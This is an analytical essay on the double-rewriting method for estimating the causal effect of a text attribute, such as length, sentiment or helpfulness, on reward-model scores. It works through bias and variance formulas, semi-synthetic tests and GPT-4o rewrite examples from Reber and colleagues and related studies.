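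Balance matters even without confounding. If 900 of 1,000 reviews were positive and 40% of each kind contained typos, the single-rewrite ATE would be 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.64. The reward model would appear to penalise positive sentiment because most rewrites turned positive reviews into negative ones. Selecting equal numbers of each kind would avoid this, but the ATE would then describe the balanced sample rather than the original population.

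Biases can also cancel by accident. With the original typo rates of 20% and 60%, the single-rewrite ATE would be exactly right if 75% of the reviews were positive, since 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0. A correct ATE from single rewriting therefore does not prove that the rewriter changed only the attribute.

We can also use the model to interpret the gaps between originals and second rewrites in the eight ELI5 answers. An original and its second rewrite have the same W and Z, so the gap of 0.0085 for the long answers estimates o₁ − a, and the gap of 0.0250 for the short ones estimates a − o₀. This assumes that the second rewrite restores the attribute, here length, which GPT-4o may not have done.

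## Does the method recover effects that are known in advance?

Nobody knows the true effect of an attribute on an ordinary reward model, so estimates can't be checked against it. Reber and colleagues therefore built three semi-synthetic tests from real texts and real GPT-4o rewrites. In each test, they introduced a correlation between the attribute and something else that affects the score. This correlation biases the naive estimate, and the test checks whether it also biases the double-rewriting estimate. In two of the tests, they also had reason to expect a true effect of about zero. None of the tests has a known nonzero effect, which limits what a good result can prove.

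### Typos in reviews that begin with a vowel

This test uses film reviews from the IMDB dataset, and the attribute is whether a review begins with a vowel. There is no obvious reason for the first letter to affect a reward model's score, so Reber and colleagues take the true effect to be near zero. They added typos only to the reviews that begin with a vowel, then scored the texts with FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 (FsfairX), an open reward model.

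The review that misspells Audrey Hepburn's name comes from this test. Its single-rewrite difference is −2.0 and its double-rewrite difference is 0. Suppose typos lowered every vowel review's score by 2.0 points, the other reviews had no typos, and GPT-4o removed every typo when rewriting. The bias formulas would then give a naive estimate of −2.0. Single rewriting would give an ATT of −2.0, an ATU of 0 and, with groups of equal size, an ATE of −1.0. Double rewriting would give 0 for all three.

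Reber and colleagues also print ten reviews from this experiment with scores from ArmoRM instead of FsfairX, so we can check the pattern by hand. In the last two columns, a positive number means the version meant to begin with a vowel scored higher.

| Original begins | W | First rewrite begins | Second rewrite begins | Single-rewrite difference | Double-rewrite difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
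| In the tilte | 1 | In the title | In the title | −0.00034 | +0.00041 |
| Up until | 1 | Until | Until | −0.03019 | +0.00087 |
| Imagine | 1 | Picture | Imagine | −0.03190 | −0.00105 |
| To heighten | 0 | In order to | To heighten | +0.00088 | +0.00088 |
| Boy | 0 | Oh boy | Boy | −0.00213 | −0.00192 |
| This film | 0 | Ultimately | This film | +0.00268 | +0.00222 |
| Probably | 0 | Arguably | This is arguably | −0.00039 | −0.00147 |
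| Back of Beyond | 0 | In the middle | Set in | +0.00601 | +0.00707 |
| this movie | 0 | A movie | This movie | +0.01471 | +0.00044 |
| Who in | 0 | In their | In their | −0.00392 | +0.00483 |

The three vowel reviews average 0.0649 in their original form and the other seven average 0.0847, so the naive estimate is −0.0198. The single-rewrite ATT is almost the same, −0.0208, while the ATU is +0.0025. With the two groups weighted equally, the single-rewrite ATE is −0.0091, a little under half the naive estimate, as the formulas roughly predict. Double rewriting gives an ATT of +0.0001 and an ATU of +0.0017.

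Single rewriting therefore did well on the seven reviews without added typos, where its average difference is only slightly further from zero than double rewriting's. Most of the single-rewriting average comes from one review, which began "this movie" with a lowercase t and had other slips that GPT-4o corrected. The difference for that review is +0.0147 with single rewriting and +0.0004 with double rewriting.

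The table also shows GPT-4o failing at a task that seems easy. Two of the three reviews that began with a vowel still do after the first rewrite, and the second rewrite of "Who in their right mind" begins with a vowel when it should not. That rewrite also lost HTML line-break tags that the first had kept, so the two rewrites did not carry the same artifacts.

Reber and colleagues print in full a longer review from the same experiment. GPT-4o corrected its opening sentence but left typos such as "teh" and "movei" throughout the rest of both rewrites. ArmoRM scored the original 0.05196, the first rewrite 0.06177 and the second 0.06195. The single-rewrite difference is −0.0098 and the double-rewrite difference is +0.0002. The typos cancel in the double-rewrite difference because both rewrites contain nearly the same ones. This departs from Assumption 1 but fits the weaker condition of equal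 mean rewards.

### Length and a sentiment classifier

Reber and colleagues also tested the method by replacing the reward model with a model whose behaviour they thought they knew. They used a version of DistilBERT, a small language model, that had been trained to classify text as positive or negative. They treated its score for positive sentiment as the reward and measured the effect of length. They reasoned that, because the classifier is very accurate, making a review longer should not raise this score, so the true effect should again be near zero.

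They sorted IMDB reviews into four groups (long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative) and drew eleven datasets from them. Length and sentiment are unrelated in the first dataset, but in the last, every positive review is long and every negative one is short. Each dataset has equal numbers of long and short reviews, and of positive and negative ones.

Let q be the share of positive reviews that are long, and s the difference in average score between positive and negative reviews. A share q of the long reviews is positive, compared with 1 − q of the short ones, so if length has no effect, the naive estimate should be about (2q − 1) × s. The counts below are from Reber and colleagues, and the last column is calculated with this formula.

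| q | Long positive | Short positive | Long negative | Short negative | Total | Expected naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 2,287 | 9,148 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3,430 | 1,143 | 1,143 | 3,430 | 9,146 | 0.5 × s |
| 1.00 | 4,574 | 0 | 0 | 4,574 | 9,148 | s |

The naive estimate did grow large as the correlation increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

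Reber and colleagues give the sample size as 9,374, but the group counts add up to 9,146 or 9,148. The counts exclude reviews whose original or rewrite was longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 9,374 may be the figure from before those reviews were dropped. The gap is about 2% and could hardly change the result. However, dropping the longest texts means the test covers only differences in length below that limit.

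Single rewriting should pass this test too. If GPT-4o doesn't change the sentiment, it doesn't matter whether most long reviews in the dataset are positive. And when the groups are the same size, the polish GPT-4o adds cancels out in the single-rewrite ATE. So the result is good evidence that rewriting deals with confounding by sentiment, but it gives little reason to prefer two rewrites to one.

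### Helpfulness and complexity in HelpSteer

Reber and colleagues repeated the design with a real reward model, ArmoRM, using helpfulness as the attribute. They sorted HelpSteer answers by helpfulness and complexity, starting with 1,287 answers in each of the four groups. In the most uneven split, 2,575 answers are helpful and complex, 2,575 are unhelpful and simple, and the other two groups are empty. These counts match the stated sample size of 5,148 to within two answers.

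The naive estimate changed a lot as the correlation grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed stable. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM, so Reber and colleagues rely on stability alone. They argue that an estimate of the true ATE should not move when they change only the correlation. As with DistilBERT, a single rewrite should also give a fairly stable estimate if GPT-4o doesn't change complexity much when it changes helpfulness.

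The printed examples suggest that a stable estimate may still be far too low. One user asked for hits of the early 2000s, and the original answer listed five songs. GPT-4o's less helpful version was only "Here are some songs from the 2000s". When asked to make this more helpful, GPT-4o added "Of course!" and a remark that the user might enjoy exploring the songs, but it named none. ArmoRM scored the original 0.10166, the less helpful version 0.05869 and the second rewrite 0.06788. The single-rewrite difference is +0.0430. The double-rewrite difference is only +0.0092, because GPT-4o could not restore information that it no longer had.

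Seven of the eight shorter HelpSteer examples that Reber and colleagues print were originally helpful. For these seven, the double-rewrite ATT is −0.0002 and the single-rewrite ATT is +0.0378. Helpfulness might have no effect on ArmoRM's scores, in which case the whole single-rewrite effect comes from artifacts. I think it's more likely that many of the second rewrites are not very helpful. If they fall short to a similar degree for complex and simple answers, the estimate will be too low by a similar amount in all eleven datasets, and the test will not detect this error.

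### What a flat line can show

A little algebra shows how much a stable estimate proves. In the DistilBERT test, let d_LP be the average double-rewrite difference for reviews that were originally long and positive, and define d_SP, d_LN and d_SN in the same way for short positive, long negative and short negative ones. Long and short reviews have equal weight, so the expected estimate at each level of correlation is

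ATE(q) = ½ [ q (d_LP + d_SN) + (1 − q)(d_SP + d_LN) ]

This is a straight line in q, so apart from sampling noise, the eleven datasets provide only two pieces of information, the line's height and its slope. The line is flat whenever d_LP + d_SN equals d_SP + d_LN. The formula doesn't include the scores of the originals, which carry the correlation that misleads the naive estimate. That correlation can affect the result only if it remains in the rewrites in a way that changes the difference between them.

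The test can detect sentiment that drifts further with each rewrite, but the effect would be easy to overlook. Suppose DistilBERT gives positive reviews 0.9 and negative ones 0.1, and each rewrite makes the sentiment milder by 0.05. A long positive review scores 0.85 after GPT-4o shortens it and 0.80 after GPT-4o lengthens it again, so the long version scores 0.05 less than the short one. A short negative review rises to 0.15 when lengthened and to 0.20 when shortened again, which also gives a difference of −0.05. For short positive and long negative reviews, the difference is +0.05. The estimated ATE would therefore be 0 in the first dataset and −0.05 in the last, a small change next to the naive estimate's climb from 0 to 0.8.

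A flat line does not rule out artifacts that depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o made every review slightly more cheerful when lengthening it, and undid this when shortening it, all four differences would rise by the same amount, and the line would move up but stay flat. In the DistilBERT test, the assumed true effect of zero offers some protection, because a line well above zero would look wrong. But a sentiment classifier probably ignores most of the formatting and polish that a reward model might reward, so artifacts in these could go unnoticed. The HelpSteer test has no known true effect to compare the line with.

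Even a correct estimate can change with q. The true ATE follows the same formula, with the true effect for each group in place of d. It stays constant if the effect depends only on the answer's original helpfulness, only on its complexity, or on the sum of a contribution from each. But it changes with q if, for example, added helpfulness raises the reward most for answers that are both complex and unhelpful. The true ATT can change even more easily, because Reber and colleagues vary the share of complex answers among the helpful ones.

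When the true effect is zero, any fault that pulls the estimate towards zero makes the method look better. A rewriter that returned every text unchanged would score perfectly on both the vowel test and the DistilBERT test. Two of the three vowel reviews in the table above come close to this case. GPT-4o did not change their first letter in either rewrite, and their double-rewrite differences are tiny.

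The true effect is also assumed, not measured, to be zero. This assumption is very plausible for the first letter of a review, although changing that letter means rephrasing the opening. For example, when GPT-4o moved the mention of the Australian desert to the front of the *Back of Beyond* review, the score rose by 0.006. The assumption is less certain for length. A classifier can be right about nearly every review and still be more confident about longer ones. If it gains more confidence on positive reviews than on negative ones, length has a small real effect on the average score.

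A planted effect would avoid both problems. For example, an analyst could add 1 point to the reward of every text that begins with a vowel and rescore the existing rewrites. The true effect would rise by exactly 1. On the ten reviews in the table, the double-rewrite estimate would rise by only 0.7, because in three of the pairs both rewrites begin with a vowel. This bonus would detect failed flips but not artifacts. To detect artifacts, the analyst could instead subtract a fixed number of points for each typo. The true effect would stay the same, so any change in the estimate would show that typos were more common in one set of rewrites than the other.

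### Evidence from other researchers

There still seems to be no independent test with a planted effect of known size. The closest is an experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who shifted reward models in a known direction by fine-tuning them on additional pairs in which the response with an exaggerated feature, such as jargon or vagueness, was labelled as worse. If double-rewritten pairs measure how much a model favours such features, the measured preference should move towards that of the human judges, who favoured most of them less often than the models did. On average, the gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

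This check is useful because the expected change is not zero, so a method that always reported no effect would fail it. It can't show whether the estimates are the right size, since nobody knows how much the training changed the models. The models may also have learned to penalize other traces that a rewriter leaves when it exaggerates a feature. Double-rewritten pairs would contain those traces too, so the measured preference would fall because of them rather than the feature. The human judgements of the same pairs don't resolve this, because they show what people prefer, not how a reward model responds to a single attribute.

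In 2026, He and colleagues tested FsfairX itself, but with single rewrites. Their system proposes a behaviour that the reward model may favour. A rewriter then adds it to the lower-scoring of two answers and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The proposal succeeds fully only if the first answer's score rises and the second's falls. General polish that raises every score would make the addition more likely to pass and the removal less likely, so requiring both gives some protection against artifacts.

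When GPT-4o proposed the behaviours, 45.6% of the additions and 43.5% of the removals changed the score as predicted, and 35.6% of the proposals succeeded in both directions. For He and colleagues' best explainer on FsfairX, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback, the figures were 65.3%, 58.6% and 48.4%. Additions may have succeeded more often than removals because the reward model rewards polish, or because behaviours are harder to remove cleanly. They cite double rewriting as earlier work but do not compare their results with it, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the three tests.

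*LIBERTy* (2026) offers a more direct way to measure rewriting errors. It is a benchmark for methods that explain which concepts drive a language model's output, and it supplies reference counterfactuals, which analysts normally lack. It evaluates both counterfactuals written by a language model and matching, which looks for similar existing texts that already have the desired concept value. Each is scored by how far the effects it implies are from the reference effects. Running double rewriting on such data would test whether it recovers nonzero effects when the rewriter's actual artifacts are present. The result would still depend on how faithfully the reference texts hold everything else fixed.

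## When do the artifacts fail to cancel?

The artifacts may fail to cancel because the two rewrites differ in direction and in number of passes. Either difference could change how much the artifacts affect the reward model's score.

### How unequal artifacts bias the estimates

Two quantities describe the resulting bias (neither has an established name). The direction effect, e, is the average artifact reward of rewriting toward W = 1 minus that of rewriting toward W = 0. The pass effect, d, is the average artifact reward of the second rewrite minus that of the first. If a is the artifact reward of a first rewrite toward W = 0, the possible rewrites have these artifact rewards:

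| | Toward W = 0 | Toward W = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First rewrite | a | a + e |
| Second rewrite | a + d | a + e + d |

For a response that had the attribute, the method takes the second rewrite, toward W = 1, and subtracts the first, toward W = 0. The artifacts add (a + e + d) − a = e + d to the ATT. For a response that lacked the attribute, the method takes the first rewrite and subtracts the second, so the artifacts add (a + e) − (a + d) = e − d to the ATU. If p is the share of responses that had the attribute, the bias of the ATE is

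p(e + d) + (1 − p)(e − d) = e + (2p − 1)d

Suppose the attribute adds 0.5 points to the reward of every response, e is 0.1 and d is 0.2. Double rewriting then gives an ATT of 0.8, an ATU of 0.4 and, with groups of equal size, an ATE of 0.6. The whole gap between the ATT and the ATU comes from the rewriter, but an analyst might conclude that losing the attribute lowers the reward twice as much as gaining it raises it. In general, the pass effect adds 2d to the difference between the ATT and the ATU. Reber and colleagues expect some real difference between the two, since human preferences are often asymmetric too, but an analyst can't separate it from a pass effect using the estimates alone. In the eight ELI5 answers, where the ATT was about zero and the ATU was 0.0041, a pass effect of −0.002 would explain the gap.

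The pass effect enters the ATT and the ATU with opposite signs, so balancing the groups removes it from the ATE. If 90% of the responses had the attribute, the estimated ATE in this example would be 0.76, and if 10% had it, 0.44. At 25% it would be 0.50, which is correct only by coincidence. The design does not remove the direction effect. Every pair contains one text rewritten toward the attribute and one rewritten away from it, and the two are always subtracted in the same order, so neither balancing the groups nor using a larger sample helps.

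Single rewriting is less affected by the direction effect, because only one text in each pair is a rewrite. If o is the average reward for the changeable properties of the originals, and is the same in both groups, the single-rewrite bias is o − a for the ATT and a + e − o for the ATU. In a balanced sample these average to e/2, which would give an ATE of 0.55 in the example instead of 0.6. A second rewrite therefore makes the ATE slightly worse when there is a direction effect and nothing else to correct. It can still improve the ATT and ATU, because their single-rewrite estimates include the whole difference between untidy originals and polished rewrites.

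Balance also works only if the pass effect is the same in both groups. In the invented film reviews, typos lower the reward by an average of 0.4 points for the positive originals and 1.2 for the negative ones, and the reward model ignores sentiment. This time the rewriter repairs only half of the remaining faulty reviews at each pass. The average reduction from typos then goes from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1 for the positive reviews, and from 1.2 to 0.6 to 0.3 for the negative ones. Double rewriting gives an ATT of +0.1, an ATU of −0.3 and, with groups of equal size, an ATE of −0.1, although all three should be 0.

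The confounding in the originals returns in a weaker form, because the dirtier group had more left to clean in the second rewrite. Even so, the double-rewrite estimate of −0.1 is closer to the true effect than the single-rewrite ATE of +0.2 or the naive estimate of +0.8.

### Rewriting toward the attribute and away from it

Some artifacts appear only when GPT-4o rewrites in one direction. One positive answer in the HH-RLHF dialogues lists what a criminal justice degree "is able to" provide. When asked to make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed this to "is unable to", which makes the answer false or at least useless. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to be positive, the answer again said that the degree prepares the student. ArmoRM scored the original 0.10677, the negative rewrite 0.03869 and the positive rewrite 0.10896.

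The double-rewrite difference is +0.0703 and the single-rewrite difference is +0.0681, so the second rewrite corrected almost nothing. Only the negative version contains the falsehood, which a negative tone doesn't require. The falsehood therefore makes e positive, so ArmoRM appears to reward positive sentiment more than it does. In another answer, GPT-4o changed vegetables from "popular choices" to "unpopular choices", and the score fell by less.

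The four positive answers from HH-RLHF that Reber and colleagues print average +0.0295 with double rewriting and +0.0314 with single rewriting. The degree answer accounts for more than half of each total. An artifact that occurs only in the negative version affects both estimates, so the two methods can agree this closely even when artifacts matter.

For helpfulness, the direction effect can have the opposite sign. One HelpSteer answer summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety. GPT-4o rewrote it to be less helpful as "There are pills and talking." When asked to make that sentence more helpful, GPT-4o treated it as a message from a user and asked for more details. The original scored 0.16432, the less helpful version 0.04699 and the second rewrite 0.03975.

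GPT-4o also replied to an answer about British Columbia's plan to stop changing the clocks instead of rewriting it. In the second rewrite, it thanked the writer "for sharing your thoughts on this matter". The double-rewrite differences for these two answers are −0.0072 and −0.0255, compared with single-rewrite differences of +0.1173 and +0.0439. This artifact comes from asking the rewriter for a more helpful answer without showing it the user's question, and here it makes helpfulness appear to lower the reward.

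To measure the quality of rewrites in each direction, He and colleagues took 50 pairs of responses and had GPT-5-mini add a behaviour to one response and remove it from the other. Two language models then graded the results, with 10 meaning a minimal edit that made the requested change and preserved the rest, and 1 meaning a failed or heavily altered text.

| Rewriting method | Judge | Adding | Removing |
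|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| Direct instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Instruction with marked passages | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Instruction with marked passages | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

With a direct instruction, which is closest to what GPT-4o received in the double-rewriting experiments, removal scored at least a point lower with both judges. The gap shrank to about 0.3 when a language model first marked the passages that showed the behaviour. That procedure also discarded behaviours that didn't clearly distinguish the two responses, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out the hard cases.

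One of their examples shows why removing an attribute can be harder than adding it. The rewriter added a direct reply to an answer about whether cattle can fly by putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. To remove a direct reply from a better answer, it had to rearrange the explanation, and it also deleted a closing offer to help with further questions. The reward fell from 7.062 to 5.750, but nobody can tell from those two numbers how much of the drop came from deleting the offer.

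The grades are only indirect evidence of a direction effect. Additions always started from the lower-scoring response and removals from the higher-scoring one, so the starting texts may explain part of the gap. A judge's grade also doesn't measure how the other changes affect the reward, since a clumsy removal could raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a rewriter is equally careful in both directions, as does the fact that safety-trained models are reluctant to make a text less helpful.

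### What a second pass changes

A pass effect arises when the second rewrite cleans up something the first left behind, or adds new polish. In one ELI5 answer about why shaking the limbs after a stretch feels good, the original contained a web link with a placeholder for the address. GPT-4o kept the placeholder when it lengthened the answer and dropped it when it shortened the result. ArmoRM scored the original 0.11335, the lengthened version 0.12670 and the shortened version 0.13770.

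The double-rewrite difference is −0.0110, which counts as evidence that length lowers the reward, but some of it may come from the placeholder. That part could be a pass effect (GPT-4o tidies more the second time) or a direction effect (shortening removes clutter). Within each group, the second rewrite always reverses the direction of the first, so we can't separate the two explanations in this answer.

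Repeated paraphrasing gives some idea of what later passes usually do. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight language models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The wording settled into two alternating forms, with each paraphrase resembling the one from two rounds before, rather than moving further and further from the original.

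They measured this with a periodicity score, which is 1 minus the average edit distance between a paraphrase and the one two rounds earlier. Edit distance is the amount of character-level editing needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. A score of 1 would mean exact repetition, and GPT-4o scored 0.81. For comparison, a direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, which would correspond to a score of 0.32.

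The pattern also appeared in tasks closer to changing an attribute, although it was weaker for making informal text formal (a score of 0.65). The cycle persisted even when alternating between different models or prompts.

The first pass differed from the later ones. Wang and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, to see how easily a model could produce each version from the previous one, and the previous version from the new one. Producing the new version soon became easy, while producing the previous version was hard at first and became easy later. This is consistent with the first pass moving the text into a machine style and later passes keeping it there. They also observed that the models mostly replaced words with synonyms after the first paraphrase.

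This is partly reassuring for double rewriting, because the second rewrite starts from text that already has most of the polish and probably adds less than the first pass did. The pass effect should be smaller than the difference between originals and rewrites that biases single rewriting. But perplexity kept falling over several rounds, so a second rewrite may still be slightly more typical of machine text than a first one. A reward model that scores such text higher would produce a positive d.

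Raidar, a method for detecting machine-written text, has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much it changes. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025), which builds a detector on the same idea, explains that models tend to revise human writing more heavily than text from another language model, and hypothesizes that they revise their own text least. If so, a second pass by the same rewriter should change the text less than the first.

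This tendency has many exceptions. In *Learning to Rewrite* (2024), a later detector of the same kind, the amounts of editing for human and machine texts overlapped too much for a single threshold to separate them until the developers trained the rewriter to exaggerate the difference. *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) gives a theoretical account that treats machine text as a projection of human text onto a narrower set of possibilities. Under that assumption, a rewrite is, on average, further from a human original than from a machine-written one.

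How much a text changes still doesn't determine the pass effect, because many small edits could raise the reward while many others lower it. Whether the changes lean in one direction is more relevant, and Liu (2026) examines this in *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering*. Liu starts from the idea that a machine-written text and its rewrite should be roughly exchangeable, meaning that swapping them doesn't change their joint distribution. If a pair is exactly exchangeable, the average difference in score is zero under any scoring rule, including a reward model. If the artifacts of a first and second rewrite were exchangeable, there would be no pass effect.

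Liu checked this on texts from 19 subject areas, written by four language models and rewritten by a smaller model, Gemma. The result depended on the scoring rule. With a likelihood score, which reflects how probable the wording is, 50 or 51% of the differences were positive for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3-70B. With the distance score from *Learn-to-Distance*, only 29 to 31% were positive for the same models. Liu also notes that the differences can skew systematically in one direction and subtracts an estimated average to compensate.

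It isn't obvious which of these two scoring rules a reward model would resemble. The test also differs from double rewriting because a different model wrote the text, and the rewriter had no attribute to flip. Like the grades from He and colleagues and the paraphrasing cycles, the detector results don't measure how much artifacts change a reward model's score. They make a light second pass plausible, but they don't establish the sign or size of e or d.

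### When the reward is not a sum

Artifacts that match perfectly can still cause an error if the reward is not additive. Suppose the attribute earns 1.0 point in clean text and 0.4 in text with typos, and half of the originals contain typos. The true average effect is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the rewriter removes every typo, double rewriting always compares two clean texts and gives an estimate of 1.0. Both e and d are zero here, so the formulas for unequal artifacts would predict no bias.

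If a share m of the originals contains typos, the true effect is 1.0 − 0.6m, but the estimate stays at 1.0, which is too high. The error grows as the originals differ more from the rewriter's usual style. The estimate would instead be too low if the attribute mattered more in untidy text, as it might if polished answers already score near a reward model's upper limit.

An interaction can also hide a real difference between groups. If 20% of the texts with the attribute and 60% of those without it had typos, the true ATT would be 0.88 and the true ATU 0.64. Double rewriting would give 1.0 for both, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the reward model is symmetric.

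Single rewriting doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose clean texts score 11 with the attribute and 10 without it, and texts with typos score 8.4 and 8, so the effects are still 1.0 and 0.4. If half of each group has typos, the true average effect is 0.7, but single rewriting gives an ATT of −0.3 and an ATU of +2.0. In a balanced sample, these average to an ATE of 0.85, which happens to be closer to 0.7 than the double-rewrite estimate of 1.0. Half of the typos' influence on the attribute's effect remains because the originals are still part of the comparison.

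It is unclear how often real reward models behave like this. Reber and colleagues cite work by Joshi and colleagues on text classifiers, where many features affect the output only in combination with others. For example, the effect of the word "not" on sentiment depends on what follows it. Reward models have a similar structure to text classifiers, so strict additivity is unlikely for them too, but we can infer little from this about whether the attribute interacts with the particular things a rewriter changes.

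Some examples from He and colleagues are consistent with an interaction. In one pair, both answers explain what happens when red and blue are mixed, but the better answer is concise and the other contains chatty filler. Cutting the filler raised the chatty answer's FsfairX score by 0.273, while making the better answer less concise lowered its score by 3.277. In another pair, about how many legs a MacBook has, adding a description of the computer's physical structure raised the worse answer's score by 5.734, but removing such a description from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.688.

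The worse MacBook answer claimed that the computer typically has four legs. A description of the computer's structure probably contradicted or corrected that claim, so the large gain may come more from accuracy than from description. These are single rewrites with artifacts of their own, and the two directions may have changed the behaviour by different amounts, so the results are consistent with an interaction but don't establish one.

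One reasonable reply to the whole objection, though it is an argument and not a finding, is that a reward model in reinforcement learning mostly scores text written by a language model. Such text rarely contains the typos of a Reddit answer or the stray HTML of an old film review. A developer who wants to predict what training will encourage may therefore care more about the effect of length in polished machine text than in the human originals. On this view, the estimate of 1.0 is the useful number, because the true average of 0.7 describes texts that the reward model will seldom score.

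The reply is fairly convincing for typos. It's weaker for other properties, because the language model in training is usually not the rewriter and may have different habits. The model's writing may also change during training, and if it learns to exploit the reward, it could end up writing unlike either the originals or GPT-4o's rewrites. The reply also doesn't apply when the reward model is used to rank texts that people wrote. Finally, it changes what the estimate means, so an analyst who relies on it should describe the result as an effect in text polished by a particular rewriter.

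### When the attribute comes back stronger or weaker

When a label has only two values, the second rewrite often restores the label without restoring the original level of the attribute. One answer in HH-RLHF calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. It is labeled as having negative sentiment, although it is closer to neutral or mildly positive. GPT-4o's positive rewrite begins "Certainly!" and calls the soup a wonderful example. The second rewrite keeps the "Certainly!" but calls the soup "a disappointing example of a seafood soup".

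The added "Certainly!" is an ordinary artifact, and it cancels. The word "disappointing" has no counterpart in the original. ArmoRM scored the three versions 0.10048, 0.10231 and 0.05058. The single-rewrite difference is therefore +0.0018, and the double-rewrite difference is +0.0517, about 28 times as large.

Other fairly neutral texts with a negative label went through something similar:

| Answer about | Change in the second rewrite | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite difference | Double-rewrite difference |
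|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seafood soup | "disappointing" | 0.10048 | 0.10231 | 0.05058 | +0.00183 | +0.05173 |
| Open burning | "Unfortunately" | 0.09514 | 0.09364 | 0.08196 | −0.00150 | +0.01168 |
| Relaxation | "It's frustrating to try" | 0.10144 | 0.10041 | 0.09213 | −0.00103 | +0.00828 |
| Cigarettes | "suffering from" | 0.04772 | 0.04935 | 0.05235 | +0.00163 | −0.00300 |

The single-rewrite differences average +0.0002 and the double-rewrite differences +0.0172. Most of the gap comes from the soup example, but without it the averages are still −0.0003 and +0.0057. In these few texts, ArmoRM scores neutral and cheerful answers almost the same and usually scores gloomy ones lower. Both results could be correct, since they describe different changes. A developer who fears that training will make neutral answers gushing needs the effect of going from neutral to cheerful, and the double-rewrite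 estimate would give them a false alarm.

Reber and colleagues call such attributes ill-defined. In their example, the rewrite of a question about folding clothes changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size". They look for such cases by reading the rewrites, and say they use only datasets in which the attribute is well defined throughout. Their appendix nevertheless includes sentiment estimates on HH-RLHF, the source of both the soup and clothes examples.

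Film reviews should be safer, since most reviewers have an opinion, but the second rewrite may still exaggerate it. Among the eight IMDB reviews in their sentiment examples, four of the five positive ones scored higher after two rewrites than in the original, and all three negative ones scored lower. The average change was +0.0029 for the positive reviews and −0.0049 for the negative ones. If rewriting only added polish, both groups' scores should move in the same direction, unless the originals differed in tidiness. Stronger sentiment would explain why they moved in opposite directions, if ArmoRM prefers positive reviews. Eight reviews are too few to settle the question, but the results are consistent with what happened to the review of *Such a Long Journey*.

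The attribute can also come back weaker, as it did when GPT-4o couldn't restore the list of five songs. The estimated ATT of helpfulness is then too small.

Unhelpful originals can have the opposite problem. One HelpSteer answer labeled unhelpful stated that VVMs, the heat-sensitive labels on vaccine vials, had protected over a billion people from infectious diseases. GPT-4o barely changed it when asked for a more helpful version. When asked to make that version less helpful, it wrote only "VVMs have been around since 1996." The score rose from 0.07681 to 0.07973 and then fell to 0.04489, so the single-rewrite difference is +0.0029 and the double-rewrite difference is +0.0348.

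GPT-4o had removed far more help than it had added, so this answer makes the ATU look too large. If both patterns are common, the errors partly offset each other in the ATE, so the ATE could look reasonable even though the ATT and the ATU are both wrong.

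## Does the second rewrite add variance, and is it worth the cost?

The second rewrite can make the estimate more or less noisy, as the derivation below shows. It can add noise because two rewrites rarely carry exactly the same artifacts, so artifacts that cancel on average still leave noise in individual pairs. Reber and colleagues describe their solution as introducing "more noise", which suggests that it reduces bias but increases variance. They prove that the double-rewrite estimates approach the true effect as the sample grows, and they give 95% confidence intervals, but they don't compare the variances of the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates. The derivation below makes that comparison and is not from their paper.

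### When the artifacts are independent

Each text contributes one difference to an estimate. The more these differences vary within a group, the larger the margin of error. Three quantities determine how much they vary:

- V is the variance of the attribute's true effect from text to text.
- v² is the variance, across originals, of the reward for changeable properties such as spelling and formatting.
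- s² is the variance of the same reward across rewrites.

Suppose for now that none of these sources of variation is related to the others. A single-rewrite difference then consists of the true effect, the original's reward for its changeable properties and the rewrite's reward for its own. In a double-rewrite difference, a second rewrite takes the place of the original. The variances of independent quantities add up, even when we subtract one quantity from another, so the variance per text is

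V + v² + s² for single rewriting, and

V + 2s² for double rewriting.

The second rewrite therefore adds variance only if s² is larger than v², meaning the rewriter's style varies more than that of the people who wrote the originals. The opposite seems more likely for messy human text, since a language model tends to polish everything in a similar way.

In the invented film reviews, typos lower the reward by 2 points and occur in 20% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones. The variance v² is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the positive reviews and 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96 for the negative ones. If the rewriter fixes every typo, s² is 0. Sentiment has no effect, so V is also 0, and double rewriting has no noise. But if the rewriter also added a list to a random half of its rewrites, and the list raised the reward by 3 points, s² would be 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25. For the positive reviews, the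 variance would then be 2.89 with single rewriting and 4.50 with double rewriting.

### When a rewrite keeps some of the earlier style

Rewrites are not really independent of their sources. A chatty answer usually stays somewhat chatty when rewritten, and whatever the two texts share cancels when we subtract their scores.

A simple model is that each pass keeps a share r of the way in which the text's style reward differs from the rewriter's usual level, and adds fresh noise with variance u². The first rewrites then have a variance of s₁² = r²v² + u², and the variance per text becomes

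V + (1 − r)²v² + u² for single rewriting, and

V + (1 − r)²s₁² + u² for double rewriting.

Double rewriting again has the larger variance only if the first rewrites vary more than the originals, but the gap is smaller because it is multiplied by (1 − r)². For example, with v² = 1, r = 0.5 and u² = 0.25, the variance is V + 0.5 for single rewriting and V + 0.375 for double rewriting.

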